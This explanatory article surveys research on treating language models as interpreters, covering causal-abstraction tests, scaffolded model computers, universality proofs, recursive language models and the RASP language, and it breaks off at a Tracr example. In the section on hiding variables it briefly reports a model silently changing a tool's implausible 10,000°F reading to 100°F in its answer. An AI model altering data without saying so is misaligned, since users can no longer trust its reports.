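# Language models as interpreters: programs, memory and variables in transformers

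## What does it mean to call a language model an interpreter?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. An interpreter is a computer program that carries out the instructions in another program. Some researchers describe language models as interpreters because a prompt can look much like a list of instructions, and the model's output is roughly what someone would get by following them. People already use models this way, writing prompts with numbered steps, conditions and named quantities. Whether the description is more than a figure of speech depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on what the speaker means, since people use it to make at least three different claims.

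### A three-line program, run by hand

```
b = 3
a = b
print a
```

A program does nothing on its own. *Chapter 3* of the programming textbook Composing Programs describes a Python program as "just a collection of text" until an interpreter runs it. A person can do the interpreter's work by hand, keeping track of two things on a sheet of paper. The first is a memory, which lists the variables (names that stand for values) and their current values. The second is a program counter, which records which line to carry out next.

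| Program counter | Instruction | Memory afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 3 | b: 3 | |
| 2 | a = b | b: 3, a: 3 | |
| 3 | print a | b: 3, a: 3 | 3 |

Line 1 creates a variable binding, the link between the name b and the value 3. The right-hand side of line 2 is a name, so the interpreter has to look up b, find 3, and bind a to 3. Programmers call this lookup dereferencing, and in a longer program it can run through a chain of names. Line 3 dereferences a and prints the result. The table is an execution trace, a written record of the program's state after each step. The interpreter runs this program, and larger ones, by combining only a few basic operations, or primitives: look up a name, bind a name to a value, print a value, and move the counter on.

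The procedure does not depend on the number 3. If the first line were b = 7, the same procedure would print 7. The procedure stays fixed and takes the program as data. *Metaprogramming* (Amin, 2025) traces this idea to the universal computing machine, which can run the description of any other machine. An interpreter also needs no special hardware. Source Academy's online programming textbook describes an interpreter as "just another program", and a neural network that did this job would also qualify.

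### What a transformer has to work with

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Transformers for software engineers*, a Made of Bugs blog post by a programmer who joined Anthropic's interpretability team, explains their design in terms that suit the comparison with interpreters.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). Each token position then has one such vector, called the residual stream, which every layer of the network updates. A layer reads the vector by measuring how far it points in a given direction, and changes it by adding another vector. It has no operation for erasing the vector and starting again. The individual numbers in the vector don't have to mean anything by themselves.

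Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. The attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head scores the earlier positions for relevance, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It has thousands of simple units, each of which measures the position's vector along one direction and adds an output vector scaled by a function of that measurement. GPT-3 has 96 layers. After the last one, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which completes one forward pass. Software then samples the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

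An attention head at the b in line 2 of the small program could look back to line 1 and retrieve information about the 3. Whether a given model does this has to be tested by experiment. A transformer has no named storage slots and no program counter. Its layers run in the same order whatever the text is, and all the lines of a prompt pass through layer 1 together, then through layer 2. To execute a program in order, a model must therefore either have learned to spread the steps over its layers or use the outer loop, writing each intermediate result as text and reading it back on the next pass.

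### Three claims under one name

On one reading, the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the program, and the text is only data for them to work on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the activations (the network's internal state during a run) to memory, and neurons or directions in the activations to variables. The network architecture corresponds to the interpreter, and would run any other set of weights of the same shape just as well. The trained model is then a program rather than an interpreter, and Olah's interest is in reverse engineering it. (Made of Bugs divides things slightly differently, treating the layers as the instructions of a very unusual machine and the weights as the operands.) On the weights-as-program reading, a model that receives the three-line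 program treats it much as a spell-checker treats a letter. The a in line 2 is a character in the input, and the model need not contain a variable a.

In the prompt-as-program reading, the weights, fixed once training ends, are the interpreter, and the prompt holds the program. The line b = 3 is then an instruction, and the model should contain states that function as the two bindings. This reading is behind the slogan that prompting is programming. Some experimenters have taken it literally. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes prompts that open with "You are an interpreter for my language", supply the language's grammar and formal rules of execution, and ask for the final value of every variable.

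In the model-as-processor reading, the model is one component of a larger machine. The surrounding software keeps the variables in external memory, decides what happens next, and calls the model for single steps. For the small program, a script might send the model "b is 3; carry out a = b", store the reply as the value of a, and advance its own counter to line 3. The model never has to hold the whole program. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) present Nightjar, a working system of this kind in which prompts inside a Python program use its variables directly and steer its control flow. They report task accuracy comparable to or higher than that of manual implementations (by 4 to 19%), with 39.6% fewer lines of code on average.

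Some systems combine two of these readings. *Imprompt* (2026) presents a language for prompt programs with two compilers. One produces a single prompt for the model to work through, and the other produces a stepwise system. The two can behave differently on the same program, and the paper describes both as approximations to one intended meaning that trade accuracy against cost. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) combines the other two readings. A compiler model turns a loosely specified function into a small file of weights, which a fixed interpreter model then runs. With an interpreter of 0.6 billion parameters, the results matched those from prompting the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, using about a fiftieth of the memory.

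These three claims need very different amounts of evidence. The claim that the weights are a program is true almost by definition, since every network computes something, but it is hard to describe that computation in a way a person can follow. Anyone can check the claim that the model is a processor by looking at the variables in the surrounding software. The claim that the prompt is a program is the least certain. Researchers have calculated weights by hand that make a transformer run any program it receives, so the architecture permits this, but ordinary training on text might produce a different mechanism that usually gives the same answers.

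### Telling execution from a right answer

A model can get the output right without going through the states in the table above. The rule "repeat the only number in the text" also prints 3, as does "repeat the number in the first line". Rules like these can be surprisingly accurate. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025), a small transformer trained on longer programs of this kind reached 56% accuracy at a stage when it relied on numbers in the opening lines. Large models can also get right answers from expectations based on the enormous amount of ordinary code in their training data, and *LLMs Lean on Priors* found that models relied on such expectations more than on the rules they were given.

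What would it take, then, for a network to implement the program? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer in terms of interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one part of a system while the rest runs on. Suppose there is a translation, τ, from states of the network L to states of the program H, and a matching translation, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the program. One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention first, make it in the program, and run that. If the network implements the program, both routes end in the same place for every intervention i that the translation covers:

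τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

With no intervention, this only requires the undisturbed runs to match. The extra content is in the what-ifs.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, explain the usual test by analogy with a debugger. A programmer runs the same program twice with different inputs and pauses both runs at the same line. The programmer then overwrites one variable in the first run with its value from the second, and lets the first run finish. If the first run now gives the second run's answer, that variable controls the output. The equivalent in a neural network is an interchange intervention, which swaps part of the network's state at a chosen layer and token position. The network has no labelled slot to copy, and a single quantity typically occupies many dimensions of the state vector, so Campos and colleagues use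 a method that learns which subspace to swap. If x is the state in the first run, s the state in the second, and P the projection onto the learned subspace, the new state is x + P(s − x), which leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Researchers then measure how often the swap yields the output that the program predicts, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

The first run uses the small program, and the second uses a copy that begins `b = 5`. Replacing the value of `a` in the first run with its value from the second, just before line 3, should make the model print 5. That alone is weak evidence, because by then the state may simply hold the coming answer. A better test adds a line, `print b`, which should still give 3 after the swap. An even better test changes `b` to 5 after line 2 is complete. An ordinary interpreter would still print 3 for `a`, because `a` already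 has its own copy of the value. A model that had merely stored "for `a`, see `b`" and followed the link at the end would print 5. Both mechanisms print 3 without intervention, and both deserve to count as dereferencing, but they are different algorithms.

Researchers much more often use probes, which take less effort. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the current value of `a`, off the model's internal activations. A working probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not have a variable there. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out, that information can include leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

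*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both kinds of mismatch between what probes can decode and what a network uses. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects in simple images with 100% accuracy, then compared probes with interchange interventions at each layer. In the final layers, probes read the count from the image patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, but swapping those patches' states between images did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but swapping their states could change the answer from 1 to 2. Because this is an image model trained only to count, we can't infer which layers of a language model would behave this way, but the results show that probe accuracy can either overstate or understate how much a network uses the information in a state.

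The evidence from language models is messier. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists pairing names with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, got 272 of 400 trials wrong. In 225 of those 272, a probe reading the model's internal state still identified the correct task, whereas guessing among the six listed tasks would have been right about 45 times. In a similar batch of trials, pushing the state towards the probe's choice corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that even this does not show that the model uses that direction when left undisturbed.

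It also doesn't show that the information got lost on the way to the output. In their counterexample, the right answer is either 0 or 1. The model always gives option 0 a score of 0, and gives option 1 a score of −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore picks 0 every time, even though the right answer can be determined from its score for option 1.

Other attempts to change a model's output by moving its state along a probe's direction have failed outright. In an arithmetic test in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a probe could detect whether a carry was coming in, but moving the state along the probe's direction favoured the altered answer no more than moving it equally far in random directions. The experimenters changed only one token at one layer, so the model may well use the carry elsewhere. *Decodability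 is Not Causality* (2026) makes a finer distinction by splitting activations into many features and separating those that matter to both the probe and the model from those that matter only to the probe. Deleting features that mattered to both flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe.

One problem with interchange interventions is that it can be unclear what a swap has changed. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping the entire state at one layer, partway through a model's written reasoning, strongly affected which candidate answer the model mentioned next. But the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap. Someone who had measured only the next mention might have concluded that the swapped state contained the model's decision.

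The deeper problem is that the translation τ can be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy in untrained language models with random weights, on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. A flexible enough translation does the computation itself. Most researchers therefore allow only linear translations, roughly rotations of the space, to which the proof does not apply. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow.

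Geiger and colleagues accept the result but argue that an algorithm is worth attributing to a network if it generalises, meaning that it predicts what the network will do on untried inputs. For the three-line program, a subspace found with the names a and b should still work when the names are q and z and the chain has four links. Because a swap can act through pathways the model does not normally use, Campos and colleagues also compare the learned subspace with random ones of the same size.

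## What happens when a whole model is treated as the processor of a larger computer?

When a model is the processor of a larger computer, the variables are easy to find because the surrounding software stores them. It is harder to tell how much of the computer's ability comes from the model rather than the software, and whether such a computer gives better answers than a single prompt.

### The parts of the machine

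Programmers call the code around a model a scaffold. *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, an essay from GPT-4's early days, matches the parts of a scaffolded model to those of an ordinary computer.

| Ordinary computer | Scaffolded model |
|---|---|
| Processor | The language model |
| One instruction | One call to the model, such as "summarise this text" |
| Working memory (RAM) | The context window, meaning the text the model can read in one call |
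| Disk | Files or a database from which the scaffold fetches text |
| Program | The scaffold code that chains the calls together |

The essay counts work in natural language operations, each producing roughly 100 tokens. GPT-4 managed about one of these per second, while an ordinary chip does billions of arithmetic operations in the same time. The comparison is loose, because a single natural language operation can produce a whole summary. The scaffold can also run many calls to the model in parallel.

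The comparison is weakest for single instructions. A processor's "add" instruction has one correct result, but a request to summarise a text has many acceptable ones, and the same prompt can produce a good summary on one run and a poor one on the next. Even at temperature zero, the setting that always takes the highest-scoring token, hardware optimisations can change the output, according to the essay. Errors also accumulate. If each call has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of 100 calls has only about a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake.

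### Deciding what the model gets to see

One response is to give the model as little to do as possible in each call. In *Large Language Model Programs*, Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) propose that an ordinary Python program should keep track of the state and show the model only what the current step requires. Their example program answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests, using many paragraphs that are mostly irrelevant. The model it calls, OPT-175B, was not trained to follow instructions.

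They first prompted the model to judge whether a given paragraph was relevant to the question. It was right 53% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They then had the program place the question after each of 100 paragraphs and rank the paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the question. The relevant paragraph came first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. The program had to extract this information from the model's probabilities because a model can't read its own output scores. The program then built an argument one step at a time, choosing a paragraph for each step and extending the most promising chain. This improved on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, by 6.4%.

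In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer proposes hiding even the values of variables from the model. In one example, a weather tool returns a temperature of 10,000°F, and the model reports 100°F without mentioning the change, because that looks more plausible. Meijer would have the scaffold store the tool's result under a name such as @weatherPaloAlto and give the model only the name. The scaffold then replaces the name with the value when it displays the answer to the user. Processors use registers (small named storage slots) in much the same way. Hiding the value prevents the model from altering it, but only suits steps that don't depend on what the value is.

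### Languages for programs made of model calls

Programmers can write scaffolds in plain Python, but several groups have designed languages for writing them. LMQL mixes prompts with Python-like control flow and lets the programmer restrict what the model may output. In DSPy, the programmer declares what each call should take in and return, and an optimiser looks for prompts that make the call work well.

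*AIOS Compiler* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to English. A program in its CoRE language is a list of steps, each with a name, a type (process, decision or terminal), an instruction in ordinary language, and a list of the steps that may follow. To run a step, the system retrieves relevant earlier results from external memory and combines them with the overall task, a summary of progress and the current instruction into a prompt. The model responds to this prompt, sometimes using a tool. At a decision step, the model also judges which of the written conditions holds, and the software, which keeps the program counter, moves it to the corresponding step.

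On OpenAGI, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with text and images, GPT-4 averaged 0.574 with CoRE and 0.539 when it saw a few worked examples instead. The share of valid plans was also higher with CoRE, at 92% compared with 83%. However, on one of the three task types the worked examples did better, and with the smaller model Mixtral they did much better (0.550 against 0.244). With CoRE, the model was also following a solution that a person had already designed, so some of the improvement may be due to that person's plan rather than the language.

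The main benefit of Nightjar, the system from Cheng and colleagues described earlier, was shorter code. That is a good reason for a programmer to use such a language, but it does little to show whether the model executes instructions more reliably.

### Building a universal computer out of prompts

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked what the loop around a model adds in principle. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once (Schuurmans gives 4,096 as an example), so the number of possible inputs is finite. If it always answers the same text in the same way, its entire behaviour would fit in a finite, though astronomically large, table. That makes it a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Finite automata can't do some simple jobs, such as checking whether an arbitrarily long row of opening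 brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones, because the count eventually exceeds the number of states.

A memory that can grow without limit removes this restriction. Schuurmans used a Python dictionary, which stores values under names. The software connecting the dictionary to the model had to be very simple, because otherwise it might have done the computing instead of the model. Schuurmans therefore limited the software to operations that a finite automaton could perform, mainly inserting stored values into prompts and extracting assignments from the model's answers.

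The target was a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. A universal one can imitate any other machine whose description is on its tape. Schuurmans chose U15,2, one of the smallest known, which has 15 states (A to O) and two symbols (0 and 1). For example, in state A, if the head reads 0, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to state B. If the head reads 1, the machine writes 1, moves right and stays in state A.

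Each state became a prompt. In simplified notation, the one for state A ends like this:

```
result = "write 0, move right, go to B"
if [symbol]==1 then result = "write 1, move right, go to A"
$result
```

Suppose the head is at cell 42, which contains 0. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The software fetches the prompt for state A from a memory slot called `op`, which serves as the program counter.
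2. The software looks up `i`, the head's position, and finds 42. It looks up cell 42, finds 0, and pastes 0 into the prompt in place of `[symbol]`.
3. The condition now reads `0==1`, which is false, so the model should output the first of the two strings.
4. The software writes 0 to cell 42, raises `i` to 43 and puts the prompt for state B into `op`.

U15,2 has 15 states and two symbols, which make 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for either symbol, so there are only 29 distinct cases. Schuurmans tested all of them on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, at temperature zero and without changing its weights, and every answer was correct. Any computation on U15,2 consists of these cases repeated in some order, so the model and memory together can run any algorithm, given enough storage and time.

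The model's share of this work is small. The software does the dereferencing, moves the head and stores the results. The model only has to return one of two strings, depending on whether the prompt contains `0==1` or `1==1`, except in state F, which has no condition. To help the model, every prompt also begins with 13 worked examples, each identical to one of the 29 cases, including the answer. Even so, Schuurmans describes the behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and if-then-else statements never worked reliably, so the prompts use only if-then.

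### Doing without the external memory

One could object that the dictionary and pattern matching in Schuurmans's first construction do too much of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed both in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, leaving a single string of symbols as memory. At each step, the loop gives the model the first two symbols, adds the model's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A machine that works this way is called a Lag system, and mathematicians have known since 1963 that Lag systems can be universal.

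Such a machine can imitate a tape by rotating its string. A rule that moves the first symbol to the end turns s₁s₂s₃ into s₂s₃s₁. Other rules change a symbol as they move it, depending on the symbol after it, so the machine can mark the head's position and shift the mark. Information passes easily to the left, but sending it to the right takes many full rotations. By the paper's formulas, on a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 model calls and a move to the right takes 980,400.

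The translation of U15,2 has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote one system prompt containing all the rules, then checked that gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. Sixteen of the rules output two symbols instead of one. Without them the string could never grow, and the system would not be universal.

Their description of the model as unaided is only partly right. The string can be far longer than anything the model reads, so something outside the model has to store it and move the two-symbol window along it. The loop also reads from the front of the string and writes at the back, whereas ordinary text generation continues from the most recent tokens.

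### How much of the universality belongs to the model?

Schuurmans's first computer would still be universal if a lookup table of 29 rows replaced the model. Schuurmans and colleagues prove something very similar about their second computer. Under the same decoding loop, a 4-gram model, which is just a table of which symbol follows each run of three symbols, can simulate any Turing machine. Universality therefore can't be evidence of reasoning, or of any skill that a small table lacks.

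Like the processor in a laptop, a language model is a finite device that becomes a general-purpose computer only when someone connects it to memory, so the universality belongs to the whole machine. The proofs do show that a trained model can serve as the processor without any change to its weights, whereas earlier proofs relied on weights chosen for the purpose.

The two experiments also give some evidence about the model itself, though less than their titles suggest. In the 2024 version, the rules are in the prompt, and the model has to find the right one among 2,027 and apply it. It is therefore executing the prompt as a program, one instruction at a time. By contrast, Flan-U-PaLM's trouble with if-then-else shows that a machine can be universal even though its processor struggles with a basic programming construct.

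After Gemini 1.5 went out of service, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the check on an open model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, with a shorter list of 1,857 rules. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. They froze each network and trained only an encoder, which translates the symbols into vectors for the network, and a decoder, which translates the output back. They tested 30 random initialisations of three kinds of network, and at a width of 64 every run got all 1,857 rules right. The encoder and decoder were trained on the full set of rules, so they do some of the work of fitting the table. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute universality to training the network.

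In their view, training adds programmability, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired computation. This seems the more useful concept. They also argue that an inherent computational limit can't explain a language model's failures at planning or arithmetic, since some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a user can get a correct answer from one readable prompt. The prompt it guarantees is an encoded tape for a 15-state machine, and running it could take millions of calls.

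### Storing the prompt in a variable

In most of the systems above, a person writes the program and the model carries out single steps. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) has the model write the program as well. The user's prompt, which may be millions of tokens long, goes into a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a brief description, such as the prompt's length and opening characters, and writes code to search or split the text. The session runs the code and returns a shortened printout, and the model then writes more code. When the code sets a variable called `Final`, that variable's contents become the answer. Because the prompt and the answer are both stored in variables, neither has to fit in the context window.

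The code can also call a language model. To sort 10,000 questions by topic and count each kind, for example, the model can write a loop that sends every question to another model for labelling, then count the labels in Python. An agent that had to write out each request separately would get through only a few. These sub-calls go to a plain language model at a recursion depth of 1, while at greater depths the called model has its own Python session.

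Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. CodeQA has questions about large code repositories, and BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers are spread over 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling and combining nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries. Scores are out of 100.

| Method (all with GPT-5) | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
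|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode (a coding agent), prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scores zero on BrowseComp+ because the input is at least 6 million tokens long and the model's window holds only 272,000. On that task and on CodeQA, most of the gain comes from moving the prompt out of the window, and an ordinary coding agent with the prompt in a file does about as well as the recursive model. Sub-calls matter when the answer depends on nearly every line, as in OOLONG. Without them, the code has to sort entries by keyword, although the task requires reading them, and the score falls below that of GPT-5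 alone. The recursive model also costs more, averaging 43 cents per OOLONG question at depth 1, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone.

The method brought similar gains on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems, where it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6. The chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When the prompt included hints on how to split up the problems, the overall score reached 65.6 and the method beat the model alone in every subject. Much of the difficulty was evidently in deciding how to split up the problems, which amounts to writing the program.

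A small reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), had less encouraging results. It ran 20 OOLONG questions once per condition, on inputs of at most about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 by itself, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0 by itself, 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2. According to Wang's notes, DeepSeek scored 0 because it gave the answers it had found in long explanations that the scoring rejected, so the apparent gain may have more to do with formatting than with reasoning. On a simple search task, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% at depth 2, and the average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one case, the question asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, and the system returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

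Twenty questions are weak evidence, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem with the open model Qwen3-Coder, whose OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. They attribute its trouble with deeper recursion to syntax errors, which increase when the sub-calls also write code. The method probably helps most when the input is too long or too dense for the model to handle alone and the model writes reliable code.

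### What recursion could add

In theory, recursion gets its extra power from depth. A model that writes all its working in one context can take only as many steps as fit in that context. A recursive model can discard a sub-call's working once it has the answer and reuse the space, so it can take far more steps in total than a single context could hold. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) shows that if the context grows polynomially with the size of the problem (as some fixed power of it), an ordinary model can solve only problems that take polynomial time, while deep recursion can solve problems that take exponential time. With a fixed depth, recursion is only as powerful as simpler methods such as summarising. Current systems work mostly at shallow depths, so they don't yet get much of this benefit.

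Handling sub-problems separately may also help a model solve longer problems than it was trained on, even when space is not a constraint. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared two ways of training a model on the same nested calculations, such as add(square(double(2)), 1) with arithmetic modulo 10. One model saw the complete written working. The other, the recursive model, saw only the current sub-problem, and each finished sub-problem passed back only its answer. On new problems like those in training, the first model needed more examples but eventually caught up. On problems only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

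Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. If an intermediate value in the training problems often happens to equal the final answer, a learner that sees everything can learn to copy that value, which may be a simpler rule than the correct one. The recursive learner can't do this because the value isn't visible to it. They also prove that a transformer reading the whole text could imitate the recursive procedure with little extra machinery, so the failure comes from which rule training selects. In a more realistic setting, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work recursively on texts of 64,000 tokens, each with two passages to find, and its skill carried over to texts of a million tokens with eight passages to find.

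## What basic operations does a transformer offer a programmer?

In the systems above, software outside the model did most of the looking up and storing. A model that executes a program within a single forward pass must do both with its own attention heads and feed-forward layers. Several groups have designed programming languages whose commands match those parts, so that a program in the language is also a plan for a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced the first, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They wanted a transformer counterpart to the finite automaton, which researchers had long used to reason about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

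A network built from a RASP program runs only that program, so RASP fits the view that the weights are the program. RASP is still relevant to transformers as interpreters, because a transformer that interprets programs would have to use the same operations.

### Sequences in, sequences out

Every value in RASP is a sequence as long as the input, with one entry per token position. RASP calls the functions that produce these sequences sequence operators, or s-ops. Two are built in. On the input "hey", `tokens` gives [h, e, y] and `indices` gives [0, 1, 2]. An s-op corresponds roughly to one quantity that the residual stream holds at every position.

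Elementwise operations compute each entry of a sequence from the entries at the same position in other sequences. On "hey", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3]. The expression `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` turns "hello" into "h-l-o". These operations represent the feed-forward layers. RASP allows any elementwise function because a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function.

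Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together represent an attention head. `select` compares two s-ops, the keys and the queries, and returns a grid of true and false entries called a selector. The grid has a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that could supply it. `aggregate` takes the selector and a third s-op, and gives each position the average of that s-op's values in the columns its row selects. If a row selects only one column, the value passes through unchanged, so `aggregate` also works on letters. If a row selects nothing, the position gets a default value.

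Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", the length is 3, so the keys are [0, 1, 2] and the queries are [2, 1, 0]. The selector is true wherever the two are equal:

| Output position | Query | h (key 0) | e (key 1) | y (key 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | F | F | **T** | y |
| 1 | 1 | F | **T** | F | e |
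| 2 | 0 | **T** | F | F | h |

Dereferencing has the same form. If each line of the program `b = 3`, `a = b`, `print a` occupies one position, the s-op `left` holds the name that the line assigns to, if any, and `right` holds whatever the line reads. Then `select(left, right, ==)` makes line 2 select line 1, and aggregating `right` returns 3. Line 3 selects line 2, but `right` at line 2 is still the name `b`, so line 3 needs another lookup in a later layer.

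The scheme fails if the program assigns b twice, because the selector then picks both lines and `aggregate` averages their values. RASP has no command for selecting only the latest match. Weiss and colleagues describe a hypothetical operation, `select_best`, that would do this, and they think real attention can perform it. Without it, a programmer has to find the latest match by counting, which can take an extra layer.

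### Counting with an operation that averages

A histogram program reports how often each token occurs in the input. It starts with the selector `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, in which each position selects every position with the same token. Another RASP operation, `selector_width`, then counts the true entries in each row. For "hello":

| | h | e | l | l | o | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
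| h | **T** | F | F | F | F | 1 |
| e | F | **T** | F | F | F | 1 |
| l | F | F | **T** | **T** | F | 2 |
| l | F | F | **T** | **T** | F | 2 |
| o | F | F | F | F | **T** | 1 |

A transformer has to count indirectly, because an attention head averages, and the average of several 1s is 1 however many there are. A program can do this with a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence. Every row selects that token as well as its real matches, and the head averages a value that is 1 at the special token and 0 everywhere else. A row with w real matches therefore gets x = 1/(1 + w), and a feed-forward layer recovers w = 1/x − 1. For the letter l, the head returns 1/3 and the feed-forward layer turns this into 2.

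If the input has no such token, the count needs a second head. Researchers had noticed that heads in trained models often attend to separator tokens and guessed that this was a way of doing nothing. Weiss and colleagues suggest this attention may also help with counting.

### Reading layers and heads off a program

Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than everything it depends on. Elementwise operations go in the earliest layer where their inputs are available. Two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. Reversal takes two layers with one head each, because `flip` depends on `length`, which is itself the result of an aggregation. The histogram takes one layer and one head, given the special token.

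The same reasoning helps explain an earlier finding that transformers perform worse when their feed-forward layers are moved towards the bottom of the stack. Before the first attention layer, each position holds information only about its own token, so repeated elementwise operations add little.

Thinking in layers leads to unfamiliar algorithms. Sasha Rush's tutorial, also called *Thinking Like Transformers*, uses RASPy, a version of RASP in Python, to add two numbers of any length. For 683 + 345:

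1. Split the text at the plus sign, line up the digits and add each column, giving 0, 0, 0, 9, 12, 8.
2. Mark whether each column receives a carry: 1 for yes, 0 for no, and < for "the same as the column to my right". This gives 00<100.
3. Replace every < with the nearest definite mark to its right, giving 001100.
4. Add the carries and keep the last digit of each column, giving 001028.

Step 3 computes all the carries at once, whereas a person works through the columns from right to left. The program takes six layers, or five if written carefully. RASPy may undercount the layers by up to half, though, because its aggregation adds values instead of averaging them.

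Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks to test whether they fit these estimates. One task was the double histogram, in which the model outputs, for each token, how many different tokens occur exactly as often as it does. In "aaabbccdef", only a occurs three times, b and c occur twice, and d, e and f occur once, so the answers are 1 for each a, 2 for each b or c, and 3 for the rest. In the first layer of the program for this task, one head counts each token's occurrences and another checks whether the token has appeared before. In the second layer, a head counts the first appearances of tokens with the same frequency, so the program needs two layers with at most two heads in each.

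A transformer of that size reached 99.9% test accuracy, with attention patterns much like the program's. But its training had also penalised any difference between the two sets of patterns. The result therefore shows that a transformer can represent this solution, but is little evidence of whether training would find it unaided. With training on the answers alone, the best of four runs still reached 99.58%, although its attention patterns did not match the program's.

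Smaller networks did worse. Average accuracy on the double histogram was 99.0% at the predicted size, 73.5% with one head per layer, and 40.5% with one layer. Doubling the heads in the one-layer network raised its accuracy only to 83.5%. Sorting was an exception, since the program needs two layers but one-layer networks did about as well, apparently by counting how often each of the 100 possible symbols occurred. A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on the size a task requires, and a network may find a shortcut that the programmer did not consider.

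### From a program to weights

RASP's own compiler works out the layers and heads but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied that step. Their running example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

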